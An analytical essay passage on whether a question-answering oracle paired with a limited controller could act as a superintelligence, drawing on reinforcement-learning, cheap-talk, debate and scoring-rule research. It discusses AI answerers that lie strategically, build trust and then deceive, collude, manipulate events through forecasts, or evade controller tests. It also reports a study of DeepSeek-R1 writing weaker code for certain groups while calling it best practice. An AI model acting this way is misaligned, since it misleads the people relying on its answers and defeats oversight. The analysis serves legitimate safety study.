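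A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft pointed out that someone has to specify how to convert the physical state of the world, in terms of quarks and the like, into a number of paperclips. The comment was about a single agent that wants paperclips, but the combined system needs the same conversion. Either the oracle describes the outcome in ordinary words and the controller counts the paperclips, or the controller asks for a number and relies on the oracle to use the same definition of "paperclip". If the oracle counts staples as paperclips, its forecasts could be correct by its own definition and still lead the controller to buy the wrong mill.

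An answer can also be true and plainly worded without being useful. "The mill will make between zero and a trillion paperclips" is true but gives the controller no useful information. "Output will double next year" may be true but mislead the controller if the mill will close the year after. To answer well, the oracle must know what the controller already believes, why it is asking, and which omissions would mislead it.

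Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call accuracy of this informative sort "AI-complete", meaning that achieving it would be as hard as building a general AI. Understanding a questioner this well takes general intelligence, so designers cannot program a simple test for informativeness into the oracle. This does not weaken Armstrong's premise much, since a superintelligence would have the required ability by definition, but the designers still have to get it to use that ability for the questioner. The point also blurs the distinction between prediction and planning. An oracle that decides what to leave out of a forecast needs some idea of what the controller cares about, so it may have to represent part of G even if nobody asks it for a plan.

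### Learning a world before anyone names a goal

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, have studied a small, exact version of the premise. They ask whether a system can learn about a world without any goal and then serve whatever goal someone names. The world has $S$ states and $A$ possible actions, and an episode lasts $H$ steps. The goal is a reward function, which scores each action in each state between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

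*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the task into two phases. The learner first explores without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must use only the data it has already collected to find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

Their algorithm treats each state in turn as the goal and learns policies for reaching it. It then runs these policies at random and uses the results to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state. When a real goal is given, a standard planner uses the estimates to find a policy. The algorithm can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they have very little effect on how well any policy does.

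After this exploration, the data suffice for any number of goals. Jin and colleagues also prove that exploring for every possible goal takes at least about $S$ times as many episodes as exploring for one known goal. Intuitively, a learner with a known goal only has to estimate how good each action's results are on average, whereas a learner preparing for any goal needs the probabilities of all $S$ possible next states.

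Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, established how many episodes the learner needs, apart from logarithmic factors, in worlds where the probabilities can change from one step to the next. The extra factor of $S$ remains unless the goal comes from a fairly small class that the learner knows in advance. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, showed that in worlds with a linear structure described by $d$ features, the number of episodes grows with $d^2$ whether or not the learner knows the goal. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that matter little when $\epsilon$ is small.

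| World | Episodes for one known goal | Episodes for any goal named later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate states | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ | between $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ and $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ | Jin and colleagues |
| Separate states, probabilities vary by step | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ | Ridel and Cohen |
| Linear, with $d$ features | at least $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ | at most $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ | Wagenmaker and colleagues |

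In a world with 1,000 states, preparing for any goal takes roughly a thousand times as much exploration as preparing for one. The extra exploration is worthwhile for someone who expects to serve many thousands of unpredictable goals. But a world described by just 40 yes-or-no facts has $2^{40}$ states, so preparing for any goal takes about a trillion times as much exploration as preparing for one. For anything like the real world, the encouraging results assume some structure, such as a manageable number of features or a limited range of goals.

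These results support the idea that knowledge acquired without a goal can later serve almost any goal. They are much weaker evidence about what a modest controller could do. Once the planner has the reward function, it does all the optimising, so the controller is in effect asking a planning question. The learner also explores by acting. A system confined to answering questions could not do this and would have to rely on data that someone else had collected.

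### Going straight from a goal to a policy

Jin and colleagues' method still has to plan from scratch for each goal. To avoid this, Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, tried to store knowledge in a form that gives the best policy for any reward almost immediately. Researchers now call this zero-shot reinforcement learning, because the system needs no further training once it has the goal.

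The method starts from the fact that, for a fixed policy $\pi$, expected total reward is a simple product:

$$Q = M^{\pi} r$$

Here $r$ lists the reward for each action in each state. $M^{\pi}$ records how often an agent following policy $\pi$ will take each action in each state, from every starting point, with later visits counting for less. $Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect. Only $r$ depends directly on the goal, but the best $\pi$ also depends on the goal, so knowing $M$ for one policy is not enough.

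Touati and Ollivier therefore train a family of policies $\pi_z$, each labelled by a list $z$ of $d$ numbers. For every $z$, the system learns to factor $M^{\pi_z}$ into $F_z^{\top}B$, where $F$ represents where a state leads and $B$ represents how to reach a state. They call this a forward-backward representation. When someone names a goal $r$, the system computes $z = Br$, so the expected reward under $\pi_z$ is $F_z^{\top}Br = F_z^{\top}z$. The system defines $\pi_z$ to always take the action with the highest value of $F_z^{\top}z$. Each policy therefore takes the best action according to a correct forecast of its own results, which in reinforcement learning is enough to make it optimal.

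If training is perfect, this works for every bounded reward function. If the representation has an average error of at most $\epsilon$ from every starting point, the loss is at most $3\epsilon$ times the largest possible total reward. Touati and Ollivier tested the method in mazes, in the video game Ms. Pac-Man and with a simulated robot arm, and found that about 100 numbers were enough for navigation.

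The list $z$ is the system's representation of G, and it can omit parts of G. Touati and Ollivier note that the system treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. If $B$ captured the positions of objects but not their colour, a controller whose goal was to get red objects would receive a policy for zero reward. This is another case of the problem of shared concepts, and the system would not signal the error.

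Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. With fewer, the forecasts of the best achievable reward are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some reward functions. Training is also difficult because the forecasts and the policies depend on each other. In a world with just three states and three actions, Touati and Ollivier's method had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

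Zheng and colleagues' alternative learns to forecast only the results of the fixed policy that produced the data. Given a goal, it picks the action that would be best if the agent then followed that policy. This is much closer to a prediction question, since the system no longer has to forecast the results of ideal behaviour for every goal. In the three-state world, its errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps. Across ten sets of simulated tasks, its average score was about 1.4 times that of the original method.

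The results varied a lot. The score rose from 246 to 645 with a four-legged robot but fell from 400 to 379 with a two-legged walker. On one set of cube tasks, the new method scored 3 and the best rival scored 30. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may fall short when a task needs several rounds of improvement on the original behaviour. Forecasts of ordinary behaviour were easier to learn and often more useful, but they do not guarantee the best plan.

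Other recent work is about how to tell the system what the goal is. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that the usual framework assumes the reward function is completely known by the time the system has to act. Systems commonly find $z$ by fitting the reward as closely as possible across all states. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), this can get the high rewards wrong, which matter most for choosing a policy.

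The fit also requires a list of states with their rewards. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, notes that nobody can supply such a list in advance if the reward is something like a user's direct feedback. The system then has to try things and see how the user responds. A controller that wants paperclips can describe its goal quite easily, but one that wants great novels may only recognise them when it reads them, so it would have to ask for many drafts.

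Some goals do not fit the framework because they cannot be written as a sum of separate rewards. For example, an agent might want to spend equal time in every room, which depends on its whole pattern of visits. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method can miss the best policy for such goals and offers a variant that provably covers them.

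These systems are evidence that one body of knowledge can serve very different goals, including goals nobody had chosen when the system was learning. They are weaker evidence that a system can acquire knowledge before it has any goals. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls forward-backward training "pseudo reward-free", because the system practises on encoded tasks throughout.

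Each system also learns a single environment with fixed rules, which *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) states in its definition of these models. An oracle advising on a steel mill would have to predict markets, strikes and inventions that appear nowhere in its data, as well as people who may react to the controller's plans. The oracle might also have its own preference about whether the controller should succeed.

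## Whether an answerer with goals of its own would tell the truth

An oracle that cares about human welfare has reasons to mislead the paperclip controller, and it knows what the controller will do with its answers. It can lie, leave things out, or answer honestly for years and then lie once when the stakes are highest. The controller can anticipate this and trust the answers less. But they share some interests. Neither wants the steel mill to burn down, so the controller can probably believe a warning about faulty wiring. Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from an adviser whose interests partly differ from its own, and in simple cases they can calculate this exactly.

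### Advice from an interested expert

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows something that a listener does not. The adviser sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. Messages affect the two sides only through that action, and nobody can check them, so economists call them "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the adviser divides the range of possibilities into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the best equilibrium becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied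 a correct proof.

Suppose the controller has bought the mill and must decide how much to spend on safety equipment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accidents stop production, so some amount $\theta$ is best for making paperclips. The oracle knows $\theta$, while the controller knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Because the oracle also cares about the workers, it wants the controller to spend $b$ more than $\theta$. If the controller spends $a$, the payoffs are

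$$U_{\text{controller}} = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad U_{\text{oracle}} = -(a-\theta-b)^2$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.1. If the controller believed every number the oracle reported, the oracle would add 0.1 to the true number. If the controller expected this and subtracted 0.1, the oracle would add 0.2 instead, so exact reports are not credible.

A vaguer report can be trusted. Suppose the oracle says only whether $\theta$ is below or above 0.3. The controller spends 0.15 if it hears "below" and 0.65 if it hears "above", the midpoints of the intervals from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. When $\theta$ is exactly 0.3, the oracle would like the controller to spend 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it does not mind which message it sends. It prefers "below" for any lower $\theta$ and "above" for any higher $\theta$, so it has no reason to lie. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives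 the controller's average loss in this case as 37/1200, or about 0.031. Without advice, the controller would always spend 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average.

The oracle could not credibly use three messages. To remove the temptation to exaggerate at each boundary, every interval has to be longer than the one below it by $4b$. Adding up these differences shows that $N$ messages are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

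For three messages and $b = 0.1$, the left side is 1.2. When $b$ reaches 0.25, even two messages are too many, and the controller learns nothing. The table gives the results for several sizes of disagreement.

| Disagreement $b$ | Most messages the oracle can credibly use | Controller's average loss, as a share of its loss without advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
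| 0.2 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

The oracle loses from this too. In this example, its average loss in equilibrium is $b^2$ more than the controller's, so with $b = 0.1$ it loses about 0.041. If it could bind itself to tell the truth, it would lose only 0.01. An oracle that disagreed with the controller in this way would therefore want a way to prove its honesty.

However, the two sides in the example have fairly similar goals. Both want more spending when more spending is useful, and they differ only about how much. An oracle that wanted the mill to fail would want the controller to spend most when spending was useless. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs they would get if the messages carried no information. An oracle that values welfare and a controller that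 values paperclips are rarely opposed that completely, but they come close when the controller asks how to turn a city into wire.

Blume and colleagues showed that an adviser can sometimes credibly say more if a small fraction of its messages arrive garbled. The listener knows that a message might be an error, so it acts more cautiously. When $\theta$ is low, that caution moves spending up towards what the oracle wants, which reduces the oracle's incentive to exaggerate. With $b = 0.1$ and one message in 126 garbled, the oracle can use three messages, and the controller's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. This improvement is tiny, but the controller gets it from the same oracle by changing only the rules of the conversation. Noise also makes some communication possible when $b$ is between 0.25 and 0.5.

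The basic model has one adviser, one exchange and no way to check or pay for advice. An oracle's controller may have much more power to change the rules, since it might be able to test answers, reward good ones, reset the oracle between questions or consult several oracles. But the model also assumes that the listener understands the adviser's interests and draws the right conclusion from every message, and a human-level controller could easily misjudge a superintelligence. A perfectly rational listener can protect itself by ignoring a hostile adviser, but one that the adviser can fool may end up worse off than if it had never asked.

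### Answers the controller can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. This is much better for the controller, which can learn from silence. If the oracle could easily prove that the mill was safe and does not, the controller can infer that the mill probably isn't safe.

For some questions, the controller is in nearly this position because it can easily check the answers. A working setting of the mill's 40 switches is hard to find, but the controller can try the one it receives. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, so the controller doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it.

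A forum essay, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, describes a genie far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined, which hates its owner and wants to destroy civilisation. It is trapped in a bottle and can speak only through a filter that the owner controls. The owner could still gain from talking to it if the filter releases only correct proofs of a theorem that the owner has chosen, because the genie's hatred cannot make a released proof wrong.

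The genie can still refuse to answer, or falsely claim that no proof exists. A proof may be easy to check, but a claim that none exists may be as hard to check as the original problem is to solve. Checking therefore protects the controller from bad answers but doesn't ensure that it gets good ones.

Many problems also have more than one correct answer. If a thousand furnace designs would pass the controller's tests, a hostile oracle can choose one that will crack in the fifth year. The controller can ask for a specific design, such as the shortest, which leaves an honest oracle no choice. But the controller usually can't check that no shorter design exists, so it still needs the oracle to want to find the shortest one.

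Forecasts are even harder to check. The controller can find out whether the predicted strike happens only if it buys the mill. If it leases the wire factory instead, it never learns what would have happened at the mill. Neither a strike nor its absence would refute a forecast of a 30% chance, so the controller would need many such forecasts to tell whether the oracle was biased. By then the oracle might have built a good record on small decisions and be ready to exploit it on a large one.

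Resetting the oracle after each question would stop it from remembering its earlier answers, but it could still guess that it had given some. Resetting would also remove a reason to tell the truth, since an adviser that expects no future questions has no reputation to protect. If the oracle cared mainly about its own survival, the controller could preserve each copy that gave a good answer and delete the others, much as Armstrong's gunman controls his victim. The oracle in the paperclip case would be harder to control this way because it cares about human welfare, and it might accept deletion if a lie would save enough people.

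Armstrong's argument depends on accurate answers about what a decision would lead to, and the controller mostly cannot check those answers in time. The controller and answerer together could still be superhuman at some tasks where the answers can be checked, such as designing alloys that the controller can test in a laboratory.

### Paying for good answers

A controller that has to act before it can check an answer may be able to make the oracle's reward depend on what happens afterwards. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies an adviser who has a stake in the decision. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster how likely rain is before choosing between holding a ceremony in a park and renting a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may receive a kickback if the mayor rents it.

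Boutilier's solution is to give the forecaster a payment that cancels his stake in the mayor's choice. If the kickback is worth 100 dollars, the mayor pays him 100 dollars whenever she chooses the park, so he gains the same amount from either venue. She also rewards him for accuracy. He then does best by honestly reporting his estimate of the chance of rain.

This works exactly only if the mayor knows the size of the kickback, but she can limit the damage if she gets it wrong. Suppose the kickback is really 150 dollars, so the forecaster still gains 50 dollars when she rents the hall, and she will rent it if he reports at least a 50% chance of rain. If a misreport of ten percentage points costs him an average of 50 dollars in lost accuracy rewards, he will lie only when he believes the chance of rain is between 40% and 50%. With a standard reward, in which the cost of a misreport grows with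 the square of its size, multiplying the reward by 100 narrows this range to one percentage point. These lies also do little harm, because they happen when the park and the hall are almost equally good choices.

Boutilier proved more generally that when the listener's uncertainty about the adviser's stake is bounded, so are the adviser's incentive to lie, the size of its lies and the listener's loss. A controller could therefore cope with considerable hostility if it understood the oracle's interests fairly well and could offer a large enough reward for accuracy. But that reward has to be large compared with whatever part of the stake the controller has not offset. An oracle that thinks a lie would save a million lives has an enormous stake, so even a small mistake in estimating it would leave the oracle with a strong reason to lie.

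The mayor can also see whether it rained whichever venue she chose, an advantage the controller lacks. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, studied the harder case in which a client learns only the result of the option she takes. Their expert, who has no stake of his own, recommends an option and predicts how it will turn out. They proved that rewarding him for the accuracy of the whole prediction would distort the recommendation, because he would favour options with predictable results. Any payment scheme that always avoids this distortion amounts to giving or selling him shares in the client's project. If the client offers shares at a range of prices, his purchases also show how well he expects the project to do on average.

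It is harder to choose the expert's share when he has to do costly research that the client cannot observe. If the share is small, he may not do the research, and if it is large, the client may pay far more than the research was worth. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for the payment that minimises the client's worst possible shortfall compared with an ideal arrangement, in which she controls the expert and knows what he knows. With one expert, the best contract gives him half the profit. The shortfall is then at most half of what the project would be expected to earn under the ideal arrangement, and no other contract guarantees a lower limit. With three experts, each should get a quarter of the profit, and the limit on the shortfall rises to three quarters of those expected earnings.

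An oracle that cares about human welfare wouldn't value a share of the paperclips, so the controller would have to offer something else, such as funding a certain amount of medical care for every thousand paperclips the mill makes. If the care does more good than the paperclips do harm, the oracle will want as many paperclips as possible and should give excellent advice. Many companies could offer a benevolent superintelligence a deal like this. But a controller that means to turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips has nothing to offer that would outweigh the harm.

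The oracle also has to believe that the controller will give it the promised reward. Armstrong's scheme of promising a reward and then withholding it has the same weakness, but here the controller might be sincere and still have trouble proving it.

### Setting answerers against one another

With two or more oracles, the controller could hope that each would expose the others' lies. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, November 2026) models this idea mathematically. A person has to choose the right answer to a question, which one or more superintelligent answerers know. An answerer scores 1 if the person chooses it, plus $\epsilon$ if the person is right. An answerer with a positive $\epsilon$ wishes the person well, while one with a negative $\epsilon$ is hostile.

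The person is easy to influence. Each piece of evidence makes an answer seem more likely to them, and they ignore that an answerer selected it. Evidence for the true answer may be slightly stronger or weaker than evidence for a false one.

Even when $\epsilon$ is zero or slightly positive, a single answerer does better by supporting what the person already believes if the truth seems very unlikely at first and one piece of evidence would not change that. Making the person accept whatever the answerer says removes this incentive, but a hostile answerer will then always lie. Giving the answerer time to present more evidence lets it convince the person of an unlikely truth, but also lets a hostile answerer strengthen the case for a plausible falsehood.

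In the debate version, the answerers state their answers in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. If they all agree, the person must accept the answer. If they disagree, they present evidence over many rounds and the person chooses between the answers. One answerer, picked at random from the winning side, scores the 1. Sornwanee considers a case with two possible answers, evidence that slightly favours the truth, and mildly hostile answerers. In this case, the answerers all tell the truth if there is an even number of them, and all lie if there is an odd number greater than one.

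When two answerers disagree, each side has the same amount of evidence, so the truth's slight advantage decides the debate. The second answerer therefore tells the truth whatever the first has said. The first expects this and also tells the truth, because a lie would lose. With three answerers, there are no ties and the majority wins. If the first two disagree, the third decides which side wins and, being hostile, chooses the lie. The second can therefore always make a lie win by lying, and does so. The first lies too, because telling the truth would put it on the losing side.

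The theorem requires the hostility to be less than $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of answerers. With two answerers, each must care more than four times as much about being chosen as about the person being wrong. A direct calculation for two answerers shows that the truthful result holds until the hostility reaches one half. Above that, the second answerer would rather share a win for a lie than win alone with the truth, and both answerers lie.

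Sornwanee also proves the mirror-image result that if the evidence slightly favours the false answer and the answerers are mildly friendly, an odd number of them tell the truth and an even number lie. A controller would have to know how friendly its answerers were, and whether the evidence favoured the truth, before deciding how many to consult. The sharp switch between odd and even depends on the rules of this debate, so real answerers would probably not behave so neatly. But the result is still a good reason to doubt that adding answerers always helps.

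*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has a more encouraging result for predictors that compete for a fixed total reward. If there are at least two predictors, and the listener judges each option by the most favourable prediction made for it, the listener chooses the best option in every equilibrium. But the result assumes that the predictors care only about their scores. If two predictors would both suffer from the listener's success, each can gain more from both telling the same lie than from winning the competition.

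This is a particular problem for anyone who wants to use competing oracles as an argument against convergence. If all superintelligences end up with nearly the same goals, the controller's oracles will too, and they will have little reason to expose one another. Sornwanee's answerers compete because each wants above all to be the one the person chooses, and a believer in convergence would deny that superintelligences could have such a goal.

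### Answers that get worse for some askers

There is some evidence that the quality of a current system's answers can depend on whom they are for. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike paired each of 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It sent each combination to the model five times, making 30,250 requests in all, and used another language model to score how vulnerable each program was to attack.

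CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has banned. Without such a mention, 19% of the programs had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused in one line.

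One program for a Tibetan financial institution contained passwords or similar secrets in plain view and was not even valid code, yet DeepSeek-R1's output described it as following PayPal's "best practices". In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community. The site looked complete, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. A customer who checked only that the site worked would have been satisfied. Repeated attempts always produced severe flaws, whereas websites for a football fan club had milder ones.

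Each description was used in 250 requests, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. With 121 descriptions, a few gaps of roughly this size could arise by chance, but chance does not easily explain a pattern that follows Chinese political sensitivities. The scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against a human expert's ratings of 85 of the programs.

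CrowdStrike does not know why the quality fell, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's values also taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association affected its programming. Alternatively, DeepSeek-R1 may have seen little code written for such customers and done worse on unfamiliar requests. Comparing Tibet with equally unfamiliar but uncontroversial places would help distinguish the two explanations, but CrowdStrike's list of places and groups does not include any.

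Neither explanation requires DeepSeek-R1 to have had the goal of making its customers fail. The study is therefore weak evidence about deliberate deception, but it shows that a system's dispositions can make its answers worse without any visible sign. Other researchers have shown that language models can deliberately underperform on tests when they have a reason to. A superintelligent oracle would presumably be better at doing this and at hiding it.

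The controller could also use CrowdStrike's method. It could put the same question to fresh copies of the oracle, posing sometimes as a paperclip maker and sometimes as a children's hospital, and compare the answers. If they differed, it would know that some were biased. This might work well with an oracle that was careless or only slightly hostile. A more capable one might recognise the test, or notice that a hospital was unlikely to ask the question, for example if it was about how many paperclips a steel mill can make.

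### How hostile the oracle can be

A benevolent oracle would have little reason to mislead a controller that wanted a moderate number of paperclips, or wanted to win a chess tournament. It might ask for safety equipment at the paperclip mill, and the controller could check its designs or pay for its help. Even these goals are a problem for convergence, because if the oracle and controller count as one agent, people could build a superintelligent agent whose final goal was to win chess tournaments. That goal is unlikely to be among the few that convergence allows.

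The original controller is different because it wants as many paperclips as possible. The oracle might help it buy one mill, then a second, and start lying when the controller planned to dig up a city. The controller would not know in advance when the lying would start. Until then, the pair would be superhuman at making paperclips. Afterwards, the controller would have to rely on its own ability and whatever answers it could check, so it would be much less capable than a superintelligence that itself wanted as many paperclips as possible.

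Incompleteness is therefore harder to refute this way. Someone who thinks that no human-built superintelligence could want to exterminate humanity can accept that an oracle would help with chess. But a controller who wanted to exterminate humanity would give a benevolent oracle the strongest possible reason to lie, and could offer it nothing that would change its mind. If every superintelligence is benevolent, the oracle argument works better for goals that would worry hardly anyone than for the ones that make people hope convergence is true.

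## Answerers rewarded only for accuracy

An oracle whose only final goal is to be right seems to have no reason to lie to the paperclip controller, because it doesn't care what anyone does with its answers. If it were superintelligent, it would by itself count against convergence, but not against incompleteness, because it would add only one goal to those a superintelligence can have. It would count against incompleteness only if it gave good answers to controllers with many different goals.

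The designers would also have to turn "be right" into a score that the oracle can pursue, and most of the problems come from that score.

### Scores that make honesty pay

Suppose the oracle believes that the steel mill will make a profit with probability $p$, and reports the probability $r$. A year later the controller looks at the accounts and sets $y$ to 1 if there was a profit and 0 if there wasn't. It then penalises the oracle by $(r-y)^2$. The penalty the oracle expects is

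$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The oracle can't change the second term, so it does best by reporting exactly what it believes, which makes the first term zero. If $p$ is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of 0.9.

A scoring rule is proper if an honest report always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The quadratic rule above, known as the Brier score, is strictly proper. The logarithmic rule, in which the score is the logarithm of the probability that the oracle gave to whatever happened, is also strictly proper. A penalty equal to the distance between $r$ and $y$ is not proper, because an oracle that believed 0.7 would do best by reporting 1.

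The controller's goal doesn't appear in these formulas, so a strictly proper rule would work equally well whether the controller is a paperclip maximiser or a hospital, as long as the answer can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces this condition to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the outcome. The assumption is reasonable for predicting eclipses, but much less reasonable when people act on a superintelligence's answers.

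### A forecast that breaks a bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes the oracle's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the estimate is below one half, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.30. If the estimate is one half or more, they rush to withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 0.98.

The oracle can be right by announcing either 0.30 or 0.98. The expected quadratic penalty is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for the first answer and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the second, so the best-scoring answer is the one that causes the failure. Giving that answer doesn't require the oracle to aim at harming the bank or to say anything false. The oracle uses its influence on the event to shrink $p(1-p)$, which it couldn't change when its answer had no effect on the event.

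A prediction is performative if it can influence the outcome it describes. A strictly proper scoring rule rewards performative predictions that make the world easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the extreme example that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

Both of the bank forecasts are accurate, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate. They call a forecast a fixed point if the expert still believes it after announcing it. They prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, some situations have exactly one fixed point and another forecast that scores better. When the link between forecast and outcome varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome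 a probability of 0 or 1.

To see why, suppose a calmer bank's chance of failing is 0.225 plus a quarter of whatever figure the oracle announces. The only fixed point is 0.30, with an expected penalty of 0.21. If the oracle announces 0.20 instead, the true chance falls to 0.275. The oracle's error of 0.075 adds about 0.006 to the penalty, but the bank is now more predictable, which lowers the penalty by about 0.011. The oracle therefore gets its lowest possible expected penalty, 0.205, by telling readers 0.20 when it believes the chance is 0.275.

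Oesterheld and colleagues also ran 948 simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen links between forecast and outcome. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, where distance is the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows how strongly forecasts can affect outcomes can make this error as small as desired by choosing a different proper rule. But such a rule must penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. In one comparison, the stakes would be millions of dollars near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

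Even where the yes-or-no remedy works, the expert prefers either the highest or the lowest fixed point, depending on the rule. The bank's regulator could choose a rule that favours the lowest, but only because the regulator already knows that failure is the bad outcome.

Another remedy is to train the oracle to ignore its own influence. The designers could repeatedly fit its forecast to the outcome of the previous forecast. If the bank oracle starts at 0.40, the bank fails 30% of the time, so the forecast moves to 0.30 and stays there. If it starts at 0.60, it moves to 0.98 and stays there. The bank's chance of failing therefore depends on where training starts. Oesterheld and colleagues think this kind of procedure could be safer, because the oracle isn't choosing between fixed points in pursuit of any goal.

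A system trained for accuracy might not exploit its influence. If all its training data are historical, its forecasts never changed the outcomes, so training never directly rewarded manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes several ways manipulation could still arise. A system might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the predictors with the best records, including those that got their records by influencing events. Or a system trained on history might pursue accuracy in a new situation where it realises that it has influence. These seem plausible enough that a design for superintelligence shouldn't rely on the system never noticing its influence.

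In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to the standard model of yes-or-no forecasting and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in that model.

### Forecasts for a controller that is choosing

The form of the controller's questions about the mill seems to avoid the bank problem. The controller asks what would happen if it bought the mill and what would happen if it leased the wire factory. If the answer affects the world only through the controller's choice, it has no further influence once that choice is fixed.

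In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which makes the forecast false, while a forecast of few cases may lead it to do nothing, which also makes the forecast false. There may therefore be no correct forecast. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that someone who knows only which factors can affect which can be sure a correct forecast exists only if the forecast's conditions, such as whether there is distancing, block every path from the forecast to the outcome.

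Even when a correct forecast exists, a false one can score better. Suppose the mill would meet the controller's target with probability 0.5 and the factory with probability 0.25. If the oracle reports these probabilities, the controller buys the mill, and the oracle's expected penalty is 0.25. If it instead reports 0.2 for the mill, the controller leases the factory, and the expected penalty is only about 0.19. Because the controller never buys the mill, nobody learns that the forecast for it was false. (The numbers come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm.) Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids this problem for every way a forecast might affect a choice.

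This is bad for the combined system, because the oracle would steer every controller towards dull options. However, the controller can change how it scores. Boeken and colleagues suggest penalising only $(r-p)^2$, the part of the penalty that comes from being wrong. The bank oracle would then be indifferent between 0.30 and 0.98, and the mill oracle would gain nothing from an easier question. The controller doesn't know $p$, but it can estimate the penalty if it sees $n$ similar cases under the same forecast. If a share $\hat p$ of them succeed, the estimate is

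$$(\hat p - r)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

The second term corrects for luck, and the estimate is right on average for any $n \geq 2$. A controller that buys hundreds of similar mills could use this rule, but one making a single unusual purchase could not. The rule also gives the oracle no reason to be truthful about options the controller never takes.

A controller could instead choose at random occasionally, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, and scale up the penalties for rarely chosen options to compensate. People would find this hard to accept when some options are terrible, but for a paperclip maximiser the only drawback would be the lost paperclips.

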